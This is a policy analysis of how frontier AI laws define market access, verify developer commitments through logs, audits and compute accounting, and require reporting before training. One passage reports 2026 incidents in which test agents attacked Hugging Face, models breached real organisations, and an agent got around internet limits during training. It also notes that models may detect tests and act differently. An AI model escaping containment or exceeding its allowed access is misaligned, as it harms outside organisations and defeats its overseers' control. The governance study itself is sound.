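The laws also differ on whether an updated version counts as a new model. In the Commission's view, everything the original developer does to a model after its large pre-training run starts is part of the same model's lifecycle, including fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) summarises the rule as "never a new model". A developer therefore enters the market once per pre-training run, but must keep its documentation up to date and keep managing systemic risks afterwards.

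SB 53 instead requires a report for each new model and each "substantially modified" version. The statute doesn't define "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so each sets its own test for when a modified model needs a report. This is flexible, but two developers could make the same change and only one would publish a report.

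When another company offers the model in its own product, the EU normally holds the original developer responsible for the model and the other company responsible for the product. This holds even if the other company is outside the EU and only later brings its product there, unless the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market. In the Commission's view, a company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Its duties then cover only the modification.

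The one-third threshold is very high for frontier models. To cross it, a company modifying a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would need more than 10^25, the amount above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) objects that institutions have materially changed what open models can do with small data sets and far less than a third of the original computation. It gives no figures, but the objection is sound in principle, because removing a model's refusals takes much less computation than teaching it a new language and is likely to concern a safety regulator more.

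SB 53 covers developers that themselves use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, so a company that resells or lightly adapts such a model is probably outside it. The 2025 version of New York's act also covered smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs (distillation) if the computation cost more than $5 million, but the amended act has no such rule.

### Developer, model, version or use

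Many of these difficulties come from an earlier choice about what the regulator is admitting to the market. There are four candidates, and existing or proposed laws use all of them:

- *The developer.* Under the amended RAISE Act, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the company must renew it at least every two years. No official has to approve it, so this is a notification much like the one for European telecoms companies.
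- *The model.* The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models attach to each model that a company places on the market.
- *The version.* SB 53 requires a fresh report when a developer deploys a substantially modified version.
- *The use.* A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI materially affected a person's access to work, banking, insurance or similar services. Legislators considered it until March 2025.

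Regulating how models are used lets developers build freely and puts the checks where harm to a customer occurs. But Ball and Ramakrishnan think it can become the most burdensome option because it reaches so many companies. Under HB 1709, they argue, a small business might have had to write an impact assessment for posting a job advertisement on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees it. A business that uses a model is also unlikely to find a dangerous tendency that arose in training.

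### The case for regulating developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying the law based on a company's characteristics, rather than on whether one of its models passes a technical threshold. Their illustrative rule would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They leave open what the law should require, which could range from publishing information to accepting oversight as intensive as that of nuclear plants.

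They first argue that training compute is an increasingly poor indicator of danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by working on them for longer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, yet its training compute was almost certainly below the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed the same month. A law that used this threshold to decide which models to check before market access would have admitted o1-mini without a check.

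Training compute is also hard to count. It is unclear whether the total should include computation lost when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, or computation used to generate training data with other models. If models one day keep learning while customers use them, training will have no clear end. Legislators can answer these questions, but different states may answer them differently, and developers would have an incentive to arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

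A law could regulate models based on dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive users, instead of compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that this would give developers a commercial reason not to test for those properties, since finding one would bring the company under regulation.

They argue that requiring full disclosure for every small change to a model would be unworkable, while a general definition of a new model could miss the changes that matter. They would instead require a covered company to report at regular intervals on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in all its models, including those in training. Between reports, the company would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial extra risk of severe harm.

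Finally, some risks do not come from any single model. A spy may steal a method for training powerful models, or an employee may sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together, for instance if one is a skilled autonomous agent and the other can give instructions for making a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the company's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Product-by-product approval is better suited to drugs, which do not usually become more dangerous after they leave the factory.

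They address two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. They reply that courts and banking regulators already treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be conspicuous among the five to ten American firms at the frontier. The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models from companies that the rule does not cover. They say that if many actors could make such models, regulating the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough, and they admit that they have no very good answer for the rest.

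The proposal to require regular reports and disclosure of major decisions is meant to make the difference between an old model and a new one legally irrelevant, but it only partly succeeds. The duty to disclose major decisions still depends on what counts as a *substantial* gain in capability, and the company would have to judge this before it knew the result. The regular reports are a real improvement because they arrive whether or not the company thinks anything important has changed. But they cannot replace a check on a particular release, because a harmful model may come out the day after a report.

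SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act already combine the two approaches, using training compute to identify frontier developers and revenue to select the large ones. Ball has praised SB 53 (Tran, 2025, *Governing Frontier AI*). But tests based on revenue and on research spending can give different results. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell is the kind most likely to keep its models in-house. If it spent $2 billion a year on research, it would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's test but escape the state laws' duties on internal use.

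### Whether training should count

Some duties begin before a model reaches the market. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold of 10^25 operations, or of knowing that it will, which can happen before training ends. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the first large pre-training run, according to Freshfields. In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a sufficiently large model. New York also requires a large developer to have a disclosure statement on file before it develops such a model.

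The EU duties have a weak point because the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model *and* places it on the market. A developer that intends to release its model can treat itself as a provider from the start, but one that keeps the model in-house could argue that it never becomes one. Read literally, this definition would make duties during training depend on whether the developer later releases the model.

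The case for regulating training itself is that many dangerous tendencies are likely to appear then, but this is also when they are hardest to assess. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model's capabilities may be indeterminate until training is complete, and perhaps even later. A regulator therefore cannot examine a model before training as it can before release. It can still examine the developer by checking who has access to the weights, whether test environments are isolated from the internet, and who can stop a run.

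Several incidents in 2026 raised this concern in practice. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, had probably attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face earlier that month. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes the events. The agents were being tested on their ability to carry out cyberattacks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

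On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. One of the models was internal, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work in which its most capable models use tools.

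A check at market access would have come too late for a model that was still in training or had never left the company. Neither the EU definition nor the term "deploy" normally covers a developer's own tests, and New York's broader 2025 wording also excluded training and evaluation. If the developer had already released the model, the check would have come first, but regulators would have had to examine how the company would isolate later tests as well as how the model behaved with customers.

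These incidents also do not clearly support a check at the start of pre-training, when a model cannot yet attack anyone. The danger arose later, when developers gave capable models tools in environments that turned out to have a way out. A requirement meant to prevent such incidents would have to apply before a developer first tests or trains a capable model with tools. It would also have to cover the developer's containment, since the same faulty test environment could let the next model out.

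## What evidence makes a developer's commitment checkable

Once a law has fixed the point of market access, the regulator still has to find out whether the developer did what it promised. A commitment is checkable if it has four parts:

1. a stated act;
2. a threshold or a date;
3. a record that the act leaves behind;
4. someone who is able to examine that record.

A developer that promises to test its models thoroughly and release them responsibly has said only vaguely what it will do. A more checkable commitment would be to run a set of cyberattack tests on the final version of every model at least 14 days before release, and to add a filter and identity checks if the model solves more than 20% of the tasks. The developer would also commit to keeping the test logs for five years and letting the regulator read them. The regulator could then check most of the commitment by comparing the test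 date with the release date and the model's score with the 20% threshold. Without that threshold, the developer could claim to have kept its promise whatever the tests showed. The regulator also needs the logs, because it would otherwise have to rely on what employees remember.

A checkable commitment can still be a poor one. If the developer set the threshold at 99%, it could keep its commitment and still release a very dangerous model. But when the threshold is stated, a regulator can at least challenge it.

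*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) sets a stricter standard for companies that claim to have their AI systems under human control. The standard requires the name of the person who made the decision, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a power to stop the system. The company should have used that power or tested it under independent observation, or else admit that it has done neither. With the name, a regulator knows whom to interview. A regulator doesn't need evidence that the company has used or tested its stopping power to check a limit on training compute, but probably does to check a promise to halt a dangerous training run.

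At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. The promise is weaker than it sounds because the companies set the thresholds. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that AI companies define what safety means, judge whether they meet their own standards and revise their commitments unilaterally. The Seoul signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks, and anyone can check whether they did. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty had not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a similar case, in which xAI released Grok 4 without a model card although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

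Outsiders noticed these breaches because the missing documents should have been public. A skipped internal test would have been much harder to notice, so the known cases are weak evidence of which promises companies break most often.

### The grades of evidence

Evidence about a commitment comes in roughly five grades, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
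|---|---|---|
| The developer's statement | What the developer claims | Whether the claim is true |
| A summary document, such as a model card | Which tests the developer reports, and their results | Whether the developer left out other tests or bad results |
| Underlying logs and test results | What happened in the recorded tests, when, and on which version | What happened outside the records the developer supplied |
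| Direct access to the model | What this version can do now | What the developer did earlier, or how other versions behave |
| Evaluators working inside the company | How staff make decisions, and whether practice matches the documents | Whether managers are running a careful deception |

A developer's statement has some value as evidence if lying is punishable. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a materially false statement about its compliance faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). However, the developer can be penalized only if someone discovers that the statement is false.

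Summary documents tend to report results without enough detail for a reader to judge them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that companies usually disclose evaluations of their main models, but often say too little about the method for anyone to repeat them. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. If the questions were in a model's training data, its score partly measures memory.

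Logs let a regulator recalculate the reported score and see the attempts the summary omits, but the developer chooses which logs to hand over. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests random samples, comparisons between public and private documents, and protected channels for employees who know of missing records. It also suggests that auditors, like financial auditors, draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason.

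A regulator with direct access to a model can repeat the developer's tests and run new ones. It needs both the public version and a version without safeguards. It also has to confirm that the model it is testing is the one customers use, for instance by comparing statistical patterns in the outputs of both. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave this kind of access in a pilot exercise in February and March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the access covered their most capable internal models and the raw text those models produce while working out an answer.

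Outside evaluators working inside a company can ask why a test ended early or who moved a threshold, which a document request might never reveal. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators this kind of access. The evaluators still cannot stop a release, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, and they may depend on the company's goodwill. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator that can lose its access still has a reason to be careful about what it publishes. A legal right of access would reduce this problem.

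### How deep an audit has to go

*Frontier AI Auditing* turns differences in access into four assurance levels, which express how much confidence an audit can give.

| Level | Time and access | Problems it can find | Problems it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; several versions of one system and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
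| 2, moderate | Months; samples of logs, internal decisions, interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Unsampled systems; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and the right to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
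| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, the auditor takes most of what the company says at face value. It might report finding no evidence in three weeks of testing that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, the auditor might report that it reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. Only audits at levels 3 and 4 seriously address the possibility that the company is lying.

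The proposal recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced companies. According to the proposal, level 1 was achievable as of January 2026, level 2 was expected by the middle of the year, and levels 3 and 4 might become possible during 2027 if large investments began soon. By its own account, the cost figures are very uncertain. Several contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments.

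Even if the true costs were several times higher, they would be small compared with the cost of developing a frontier model. Time is a more serious constraint, because an audit that takes months can establish how a company normally works but is hard to repeat for every new version.

An auditor can also draw the wrong conclusion about a company from a correct finding about one part of it. It may test the public model while a riskier internal one has weaker controls, or approve a filter that engineers relax the following week. Safe parts can form a dangerous system. For instance, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may help carry them out as part of an agent that splits a task into many small steps. A company may also protect its public service well but leave the model's weights poorly guarded. A regulator should therefore ask which versions, settings and systems an audit covered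 before relying on its conclusion.

### A limit on training compute

If a developer promises that a model's training compute stayed below 10^26 operations, the regulator has a figure but no evidence for it, and a summary document usually adds little. Wan and colleagues list training compute among the topics on which companies are most opaque. One of these companies, AI21 Labs, disclosed that it used 6 × 10^23 operations in 2024 but stopped disclosing its training compute in 2025.

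Records of computer use are much more informative, because the calculation is simple:

*training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds of use*

If 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second run for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% of their peak, they perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations, well below the limit. Even at 100% of their peak, they would perform 7.8 × 10^25, still below the limit. The regulator can therefore confirm the promise from the number and type of chips and how long they ran, so the developer doesn't have to disclose its efficiency, which rivals would like to know.

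A regulator can check a commitment to limit computing power only if the records cover every chip. A developer that broke the limit would probably leave out a second data centre, a rented cluster or a later round of post-training rather than falsify the running time of a listed chip. To detect a breach, the regulator needs at least a complete account of the jobs that ran on the developer's own and rented chips during the period, with the chip types and hours for each. The regulator could compare this account with invoices from cloud companies. The commitment should also specify how to count unclear cases such as failed runs.

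Direct access to a model hardly helps a regulator verify how much compute was used to train it. A capable model may have needed less compute than a weaker one, as o1-mini showed, so a regulator can't estimate training compute precisely from test scores. An evaluator inside the company could ask engineers about unlisted runs, but would still struggle to prove that none existed. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that full compute accounting is technically challenging and that auditors at the lower assurance levels would take compute claims largely on trust.

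### Testing and safeguards before release

A developer that promises to test a model before release and have safeguards in place can do one without the other. As with the cyber promise discussed earlier, a model card is not enough to establish whether the developer kept its promise.

For this commitment, the decisive evidence is in the logs. The regulator needs to know:

- when the developer ran each required test, on which version, and with what result;
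- when the first outside customer gained access, and to which version;
- which safeguards were active at that moment, and with what settings.

A developer can identify a model version with a hash, a short code calculated from the weights that changes if anyone alters them. A regulator can then check a promise to test before release by comparing hashes and dates, without seeing the weights. If the tested and released versions have different hashes, the developer did not test the exact model it released and must explain the difference. If the test is dated after the release, the developer broke its promise.

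The hash covers only the weights. Engineers can change the model's behaviour without changing the weights by giving it a new tool, loosening a filter or altering its standing instructions, so the regulator also needs a dated record of the settings at launch. With direct access, the regulator can run the model with and without safeguards to test whether they work, but it still needs the record to establish what was active at launch.

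The logs also cannot show whether the test was any good. A developer might run a weak test on the correct version two weeks early and satisfy every item in the list. To detect this, an expert has to read the test tasks and the model's attempts, or rerun a sample of the tasks with better tools. Interviews may reveal that testers asked for more time and managers refused. That refusal would not breach a promise only to "test" the model, which is a good reason to specify the tests and the time allowed for them in the commitment.

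### Protecting the weights against theft

Weight security is harder to check because a thief may leave no trace, so a regulator has almost no way to check a promise that nobody has stolen the weights. It is much easier to check a promise to take specific precautions, such as letting only listed employees access the weights, recording every copy, and having outside specialists try to break in once a year.

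For security commitments, the lower grades of evidence are weak, and adding detail to them can do harm. A general statement that access controls are strict proves nothing, while a full public description would help attackers. Testing the model through an ordinary connection doesn't show whether its weights are secure, because it tests only the public-facing system, and the weights may sit on an internal system with weaker protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies, and considers further unreported cases likely.

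At a minimum, a reviewer would need to see the log of copies and transfers and compare the accounts that can reach the model weights with the employees whose work requires access. An account that belongs to a former employee would show that the company had broken its commitment, even if nobody had misused the account. The reviewer should also see the latest penetration test and the dates on which the company fixed the faults. An intruder with enough access might delete log entries, so the company should store the log where those who administer the weight storage cannot change it. It is best to review all this at the company, so that the material does not have to leave the building.

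### Studies of kept and broken promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct study of whether companies keep voluntary commitments. It covers 16 companies that accepted eight commitments in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as red-teaming, information sharing and the security of model weights. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 indicators and gave a company a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the text required. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team discussed the rest and attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording.

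The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest at 83% and Apple the lowest at 13%. Scores for some of the commitments that matter most to a safety regulator were low:

- Red-teaming averaged 35%.
- Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses averaged 34%.
- Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.
- The security of weights averaged 17% in one part of the study and 23% in another. The text counts Palantir among 11 companies without a single point, while the table of scores gives it full marks, and this one company accounts for the difference.

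Companies scored highest on average, at 92%, for marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that make no such products received the points automatically. The promise to protect children was so vague that Meta earned the point for working with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The 53% is best read as a measure of how much companies can prove in public, not as the share of promises they kept. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could keep all eight and still receive zeros on the other seven if it published nothing about them. A company could also earn a point with a document that nobody had verified. Like any study based on public documents, this one could use only the two weakest grades of evidence. It therefore recommends that governments state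 what evidence is enough to fulfil a commitment, fit commitments to each company's role, and require companies to report on what they did, for example after six months.

Wan and colleagues instead measure how much companies disclose on 100 indicators about training, models and use, whether or not they promised to. The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. A company can score very differently in the two studies. Meta scored 67% on its White House commitments but only 31 points in the 2025 index.

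The 2024 and 2025 scores are not fully comparable, because the 2025 edition changed the indicators and added companies. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* gives the same caveat. All 14 companies submitted their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information on six of the 13, and companies that write their own reports score considerably higher. Some of the decline is real, since certain companies stopped disclosing facts they had disclosed before.

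Scores for safety frameworks have a similar limitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reviewed more than 100 pages of them and acknowledges that, because it took the text at face value, it may overrate companies that promise more than they do. It may also underrate companies that do more than they write down. Regulators can ask for the logs, so they could check what a company actually did in individual cases.

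### Why a regulator needs dated versions

A commitment can change between the day a developer acts and the day a regulator checks. Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A comprehensive rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). By 8 July, Anthropic had published *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its fifth version in less than five months.

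If an inspector asks in August whether Anthropic followed its policy for a model released on 1 February, the answer depends on the version in force that day, before the rewrite. An inspector who had only the July text might blame the company for skipping a step it had not yet promised to take, or overlook a promise it had since withdrawn.

Anthropic makes changes to its commitments fairly easy to track, because it keeps earlier versions online and publishes marked-up copies. But Wang and colleagues found that companies often remove old documents from their websites or bury important ones several layers deep. A regulator should therefore keep its own copy of every version, with the date it took effect and the company's reason for the change.

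Dated versions do not prevent a company from weakening its commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. It also warns that rivals may use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points are reasonable, and a dated record at least lets a regulator distinguish a company that broke a promise from one that withdrew it beforehand. The regulator would still have reason to question a withdrawal made a week before a release.

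Assessments need dates too. METR (2026) used non-public material from Anthropic to review part of an Anthropic risk report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. When METR later updated its review, it kept the original available and explained the differences in an appendix. METR recommends that readers use the original review, which covers the risk report as METR first received it.

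### Who may see the evidence

California's SB 53 leaves much of the evidence with the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the reasoning behind the law. Legislating too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. The law therefore relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies verify their claims. Bommasani and colleagues had proposed this combination in 2025. The details are still open, including how specific a safety framework has to be and how officials should sort incident reports.

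*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that SB 53 binds companies to their own commitments but gives the state no systematic way to check them. Enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The criticism seems largely right about the original statute, and the Carnegie study partly concedes it, saying California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. The study also draws on inside knowledge that is hard to separate from its contributors' interests. One of its writers has since moved to the state office that receives SB 53 reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. California has meanwhile passed laws on independent verifiers and a registry of AI auditors, and in November 2026 a state report recommended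 mandatory testing (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

Stronger verification requires people outside the company to see more information, and there are good reasons to limit who sees it. A detailed biological test may contain the instructions it is meant to keep from novices. A list of security weaknesses helps thieves, and information about training methods helps competitors. Developers also reasonably fear that an auditor who works for several of them will carry ideas from one to another.

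But if only the regulator sees the evidence, independent researchers cannot catch errors that a small agency misses, customers cannot use it to compare companies before they buy, and the public cannot tell whether the regulator is doing its job. Companies tend to disclose too little, at least about security. Wang and colleagues accept that revealing everything about how weights are protected could weaken that protection, yet for each of their security indicators, at least one company had published enough to satisfy it. The others could probably disclose as much without helping thieves.

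Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a supervisor read the full record of each important decision while the public reads a summary. The company should give a reason for anything it leaves out of the summary and a period after which it must release it. It may keep a record's content secret, but it must always disclose that the record exists. This last rule is particularly useful because outsiders can then ask why a record is missing, even if they may not read it.

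Vetted outsiders can do the work that a regulator lacks the staff to do. They can read sensitive files in a *clean room*, a closed physical or digital space from which nobody may take copies. Advisers do the same when one company considers buying another. The outsiders then publish their conclusions and give the regulator a fuller version.

Readers of a redacted summary also need to know whether what was removed matters. In its pilot, METR stated that the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. Such a statement reveals no trade secrets, and a regulator could require one from every outside reviewer.

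For the three commitments, the division could look like this:

| Commitment | Public | Regulator | Vetted outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute stayed below the limit | The limit, the counting rule and whether the developer complied | Chip types, hours and jobs | Job records, if the regulator lacks the expertise |
| Testing and safeguards came before release | Dates, version, threshold and overall result | Full logs and safeguard settings | Test transcripts and the model without safeguards |
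| The weights are protected | That an independent security test took place, and when | The reviewers' findings and the dates of repairs | Access lists and attack results, on company premises |

The regulator would not hold the access lists itself, because storing every frontier developer's security details would make it an attractive target. It can enforce the commitment using the reviewers' findings.

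Regulators and auditors also need to keep the exact questions of a safety test secret from the developer. A company that knows them can train its model to pass, which makes the result worthless for that model and possibly for the next. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore calls for test environments in which the auditor cannot copy the model and the developer cannot watch the test. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software for such tests, though by January 2026 only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

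## What developers must report before training and before release

Regulators currently receive much less than the logs, model access and interviews they would need to check a commitment properly. Most of what they receive arrives around the start of training or around release. A useful way to judge each request is by which of ETO's three purposes it serves: admitting a model to the market, verifying that the developer meets its obligations, or following how the field develops.

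None of the laws discussed here requires a developer to get official approval before training. Some require the developer to identify itself or announce the training run, and several proposals would require it to announce more.

### The EU notification

The EU's earliest reporting duty can apply before a model exists. As of July 2026, the European Commission's *Article 52* still gave developers two weeks to notify the Commission of a model that meets or will meet the threshold of 10^25 operations. The Commission's guidelines expect developers to estimate the computation before the main pre-training run starts, because they have to reserve the chips in advance anyway. A developer that plans to use 4 × 10^25 operations therefore has to notify the Commission within two weeks of making that estimate, possibly months before it has a model to test. A developer that expects to stay below the threshold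 has to keep counting, since later fine-tuning may take the total over it.

Under the guidelines, the notification should contain the amount of computation to two significant figures and explain how the developer estimated it. The developer may also argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk, for instance because its expected test results fall well below those of the most advanced models. The developer cannot use its safeguards to support this argument, because the Commission considers good safeguards part of the developer's job and still treats the model as dangerous. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments, and end if it accepts them.

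The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative. The developer must then wait six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of all models in the category.

The notification helps the Commission verify compliance by establishing which developers have the extra duties. Telecoms regulators used to request facts for a similar reason, to place each applicant in the correct licence category. The Commission only has to separate developers who have the extra duties from those who don't, which takes very little information. The developer does not have to wait for an answer before it trains or releases the model. A figure for training compute doesn't show what data the developer will use, what it expects the model to be able to do, or how it will prevent accidents during training.

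### The American reporting duty of 2023

The United States had a broader duty for a little over a year. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to notify the federal government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, describe what developers of such models had to report if the models also had dual-use abilities, meaning abilities with both civilian and military uses:

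- current and planned training, including physical and digital protection against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned the weights and how they were protected;
- the results of relevant red-teaming.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which drafted detailed reporting rules in 2024, wanted part of this information for a purpose that ETO did not have to consider. It argued that the government could hardly rely on a model unless it could determine that the model was robust against attack. The bureau was acting partly as a future customer and partly as the authority responsible for national security.

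President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. It provides little evidence of how well such reporting works because, according to McKernon and colleagues, no model had reached the threshold by September 2024.

### Eight items to share before a training run

The most detailed proposal for reporting before training comes from Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*. It builds on the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to assess risks before and during training and to share with governments what they could not publish. Belfield lists eight items but does not propose that anyone approve the run, so none of them serves a decision to admit a model:

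- *Expected start and end dates* help governments follow the field and let public testing bodies reserve staff.
- *Expected training compute* shows whether the model will cross a legal threshold.
- *A description of the training data* helps officials anticipate risks, for example if the data include biological sequences. It should also cover protection against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples.
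- *Expected capabilities*, and whether they will approach a danger level, help governments prepare. They can also be compared later with the developer's safety framework.
- *Plans for monitoring the model during training* help verify the promise to continue only while risks stay acceptable.
- *The location, owner, energy source and capacity of the computing clusters* help governments find out where large runs take place and whether any are secret.
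- *Security measures* help verify promises to protect the weights.
- *The teams and outside bodies that will test the model*, with their resources and the weeks available to them, help verify promises about testing.

The last item would make a commitment much easier to check. A developer that finds a dangerous ability shortly before release has a reason to shorten the remaining tests or interpret a threshold generously. If it told the government before training that outside testers would have eight weeks, and they later got five days, officials could compare the two without interviewing anyone. The developer would also have made the commitment before it knew which test results would be inconvenient.

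Belfield argues that several items are more useful together because officials can check them against each other. The formula for training compute given earlier shows how this could work. Suppose a developer reports a training run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, on a cluster that can perform at most 10^20 operations per second. The cluster can perform at most about 8.6 × 10^26 operations in that time. If the developer expects to use 3 × 10^26, it would be using about 35% of the cluster's peak, which is plausible. If it reports 5 × 10^25, it would be using only 6%, and officials could ask what else the cluster will do.

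Developers have reasons to keep some of this information from the public. Dates, compute and cluster sizes could help rivals estimate a model's release date, performance and cost, and details of security measures could help a thief. Belfield would weigh these risks item by item. A developer might state publicly that its security is sufficient and tell only its home government what level of protection it has reached. Testers' names seem safe to publish, since companies usually disclose them after training anyway.

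Belfield also considers the burden small, because companies already have all the information and producing documents costs little compared with a frontier training run. This is convincing for dates, compute and clusters, but less so for expected capabilities, which a developer can only forecast. Belfield acknowledges that training brings surprises. If a regulator punished wrong forecasts, developers would probably make their forecasts too vague to be useful. It would be better to treat forecasts as estimates that the developer can revise, as long as it keeps the earlier versions.

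### The case for a small registry

McKernon and colleagues made a more cautious proposal in 2024. They would have each country keep a registry of frontier models, which developers must enter before they deploy a model. An entry would contain:

- basic information about the developer;
- whether the model is open-source;
- the number of parameters (roughly, the number of weights);
- the computation used in training and post-training;
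- the amount, type and origin of the training data;
- a general description of the architecture, or internal design;
- general information about the hardware;
- security standards;
- the methods and results of any evaluations;
- the model's functions;
- how the developer monitors the model after release.

Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year. They could group related models into families and keep full information only on the most capable ones.

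The proposal's main principle is that a registry should request only what it needs for a stated purpose. McKernon and colleagues argue that long or frequent reports take staff away from research and slow releases, which is particularly hard on small companies. The reports also create work for the officials who process them. Information about a model's design or training could also leak to competitors, or to people who would use it to build a model without adequate precautions.

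They also argue against combining the registry with a licence. Regulators in medicine and aviation can enforce standards with some confidence because they understand the risks and the remedies. In 2024, safety tests for AI were still immature, so a licensing authority would have had to enforce standards whose effects nobody understood well. This argument is somewhat weaker now that developers test for more dangerous abilities and public bodies repeat some of the tests, but it still has some force because a model may detect a test and behave differently in real use.

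Regulators could also use such a registry to run simple checks on what developers report. For ordinary language models, a common rule of thumb is that training compute is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 10^12 parameters trained on 2 × 10^13 tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. An entry that listed those two figures but only 10^25 operations would probably contain an error, or describe an unusual design that the developer should explain.

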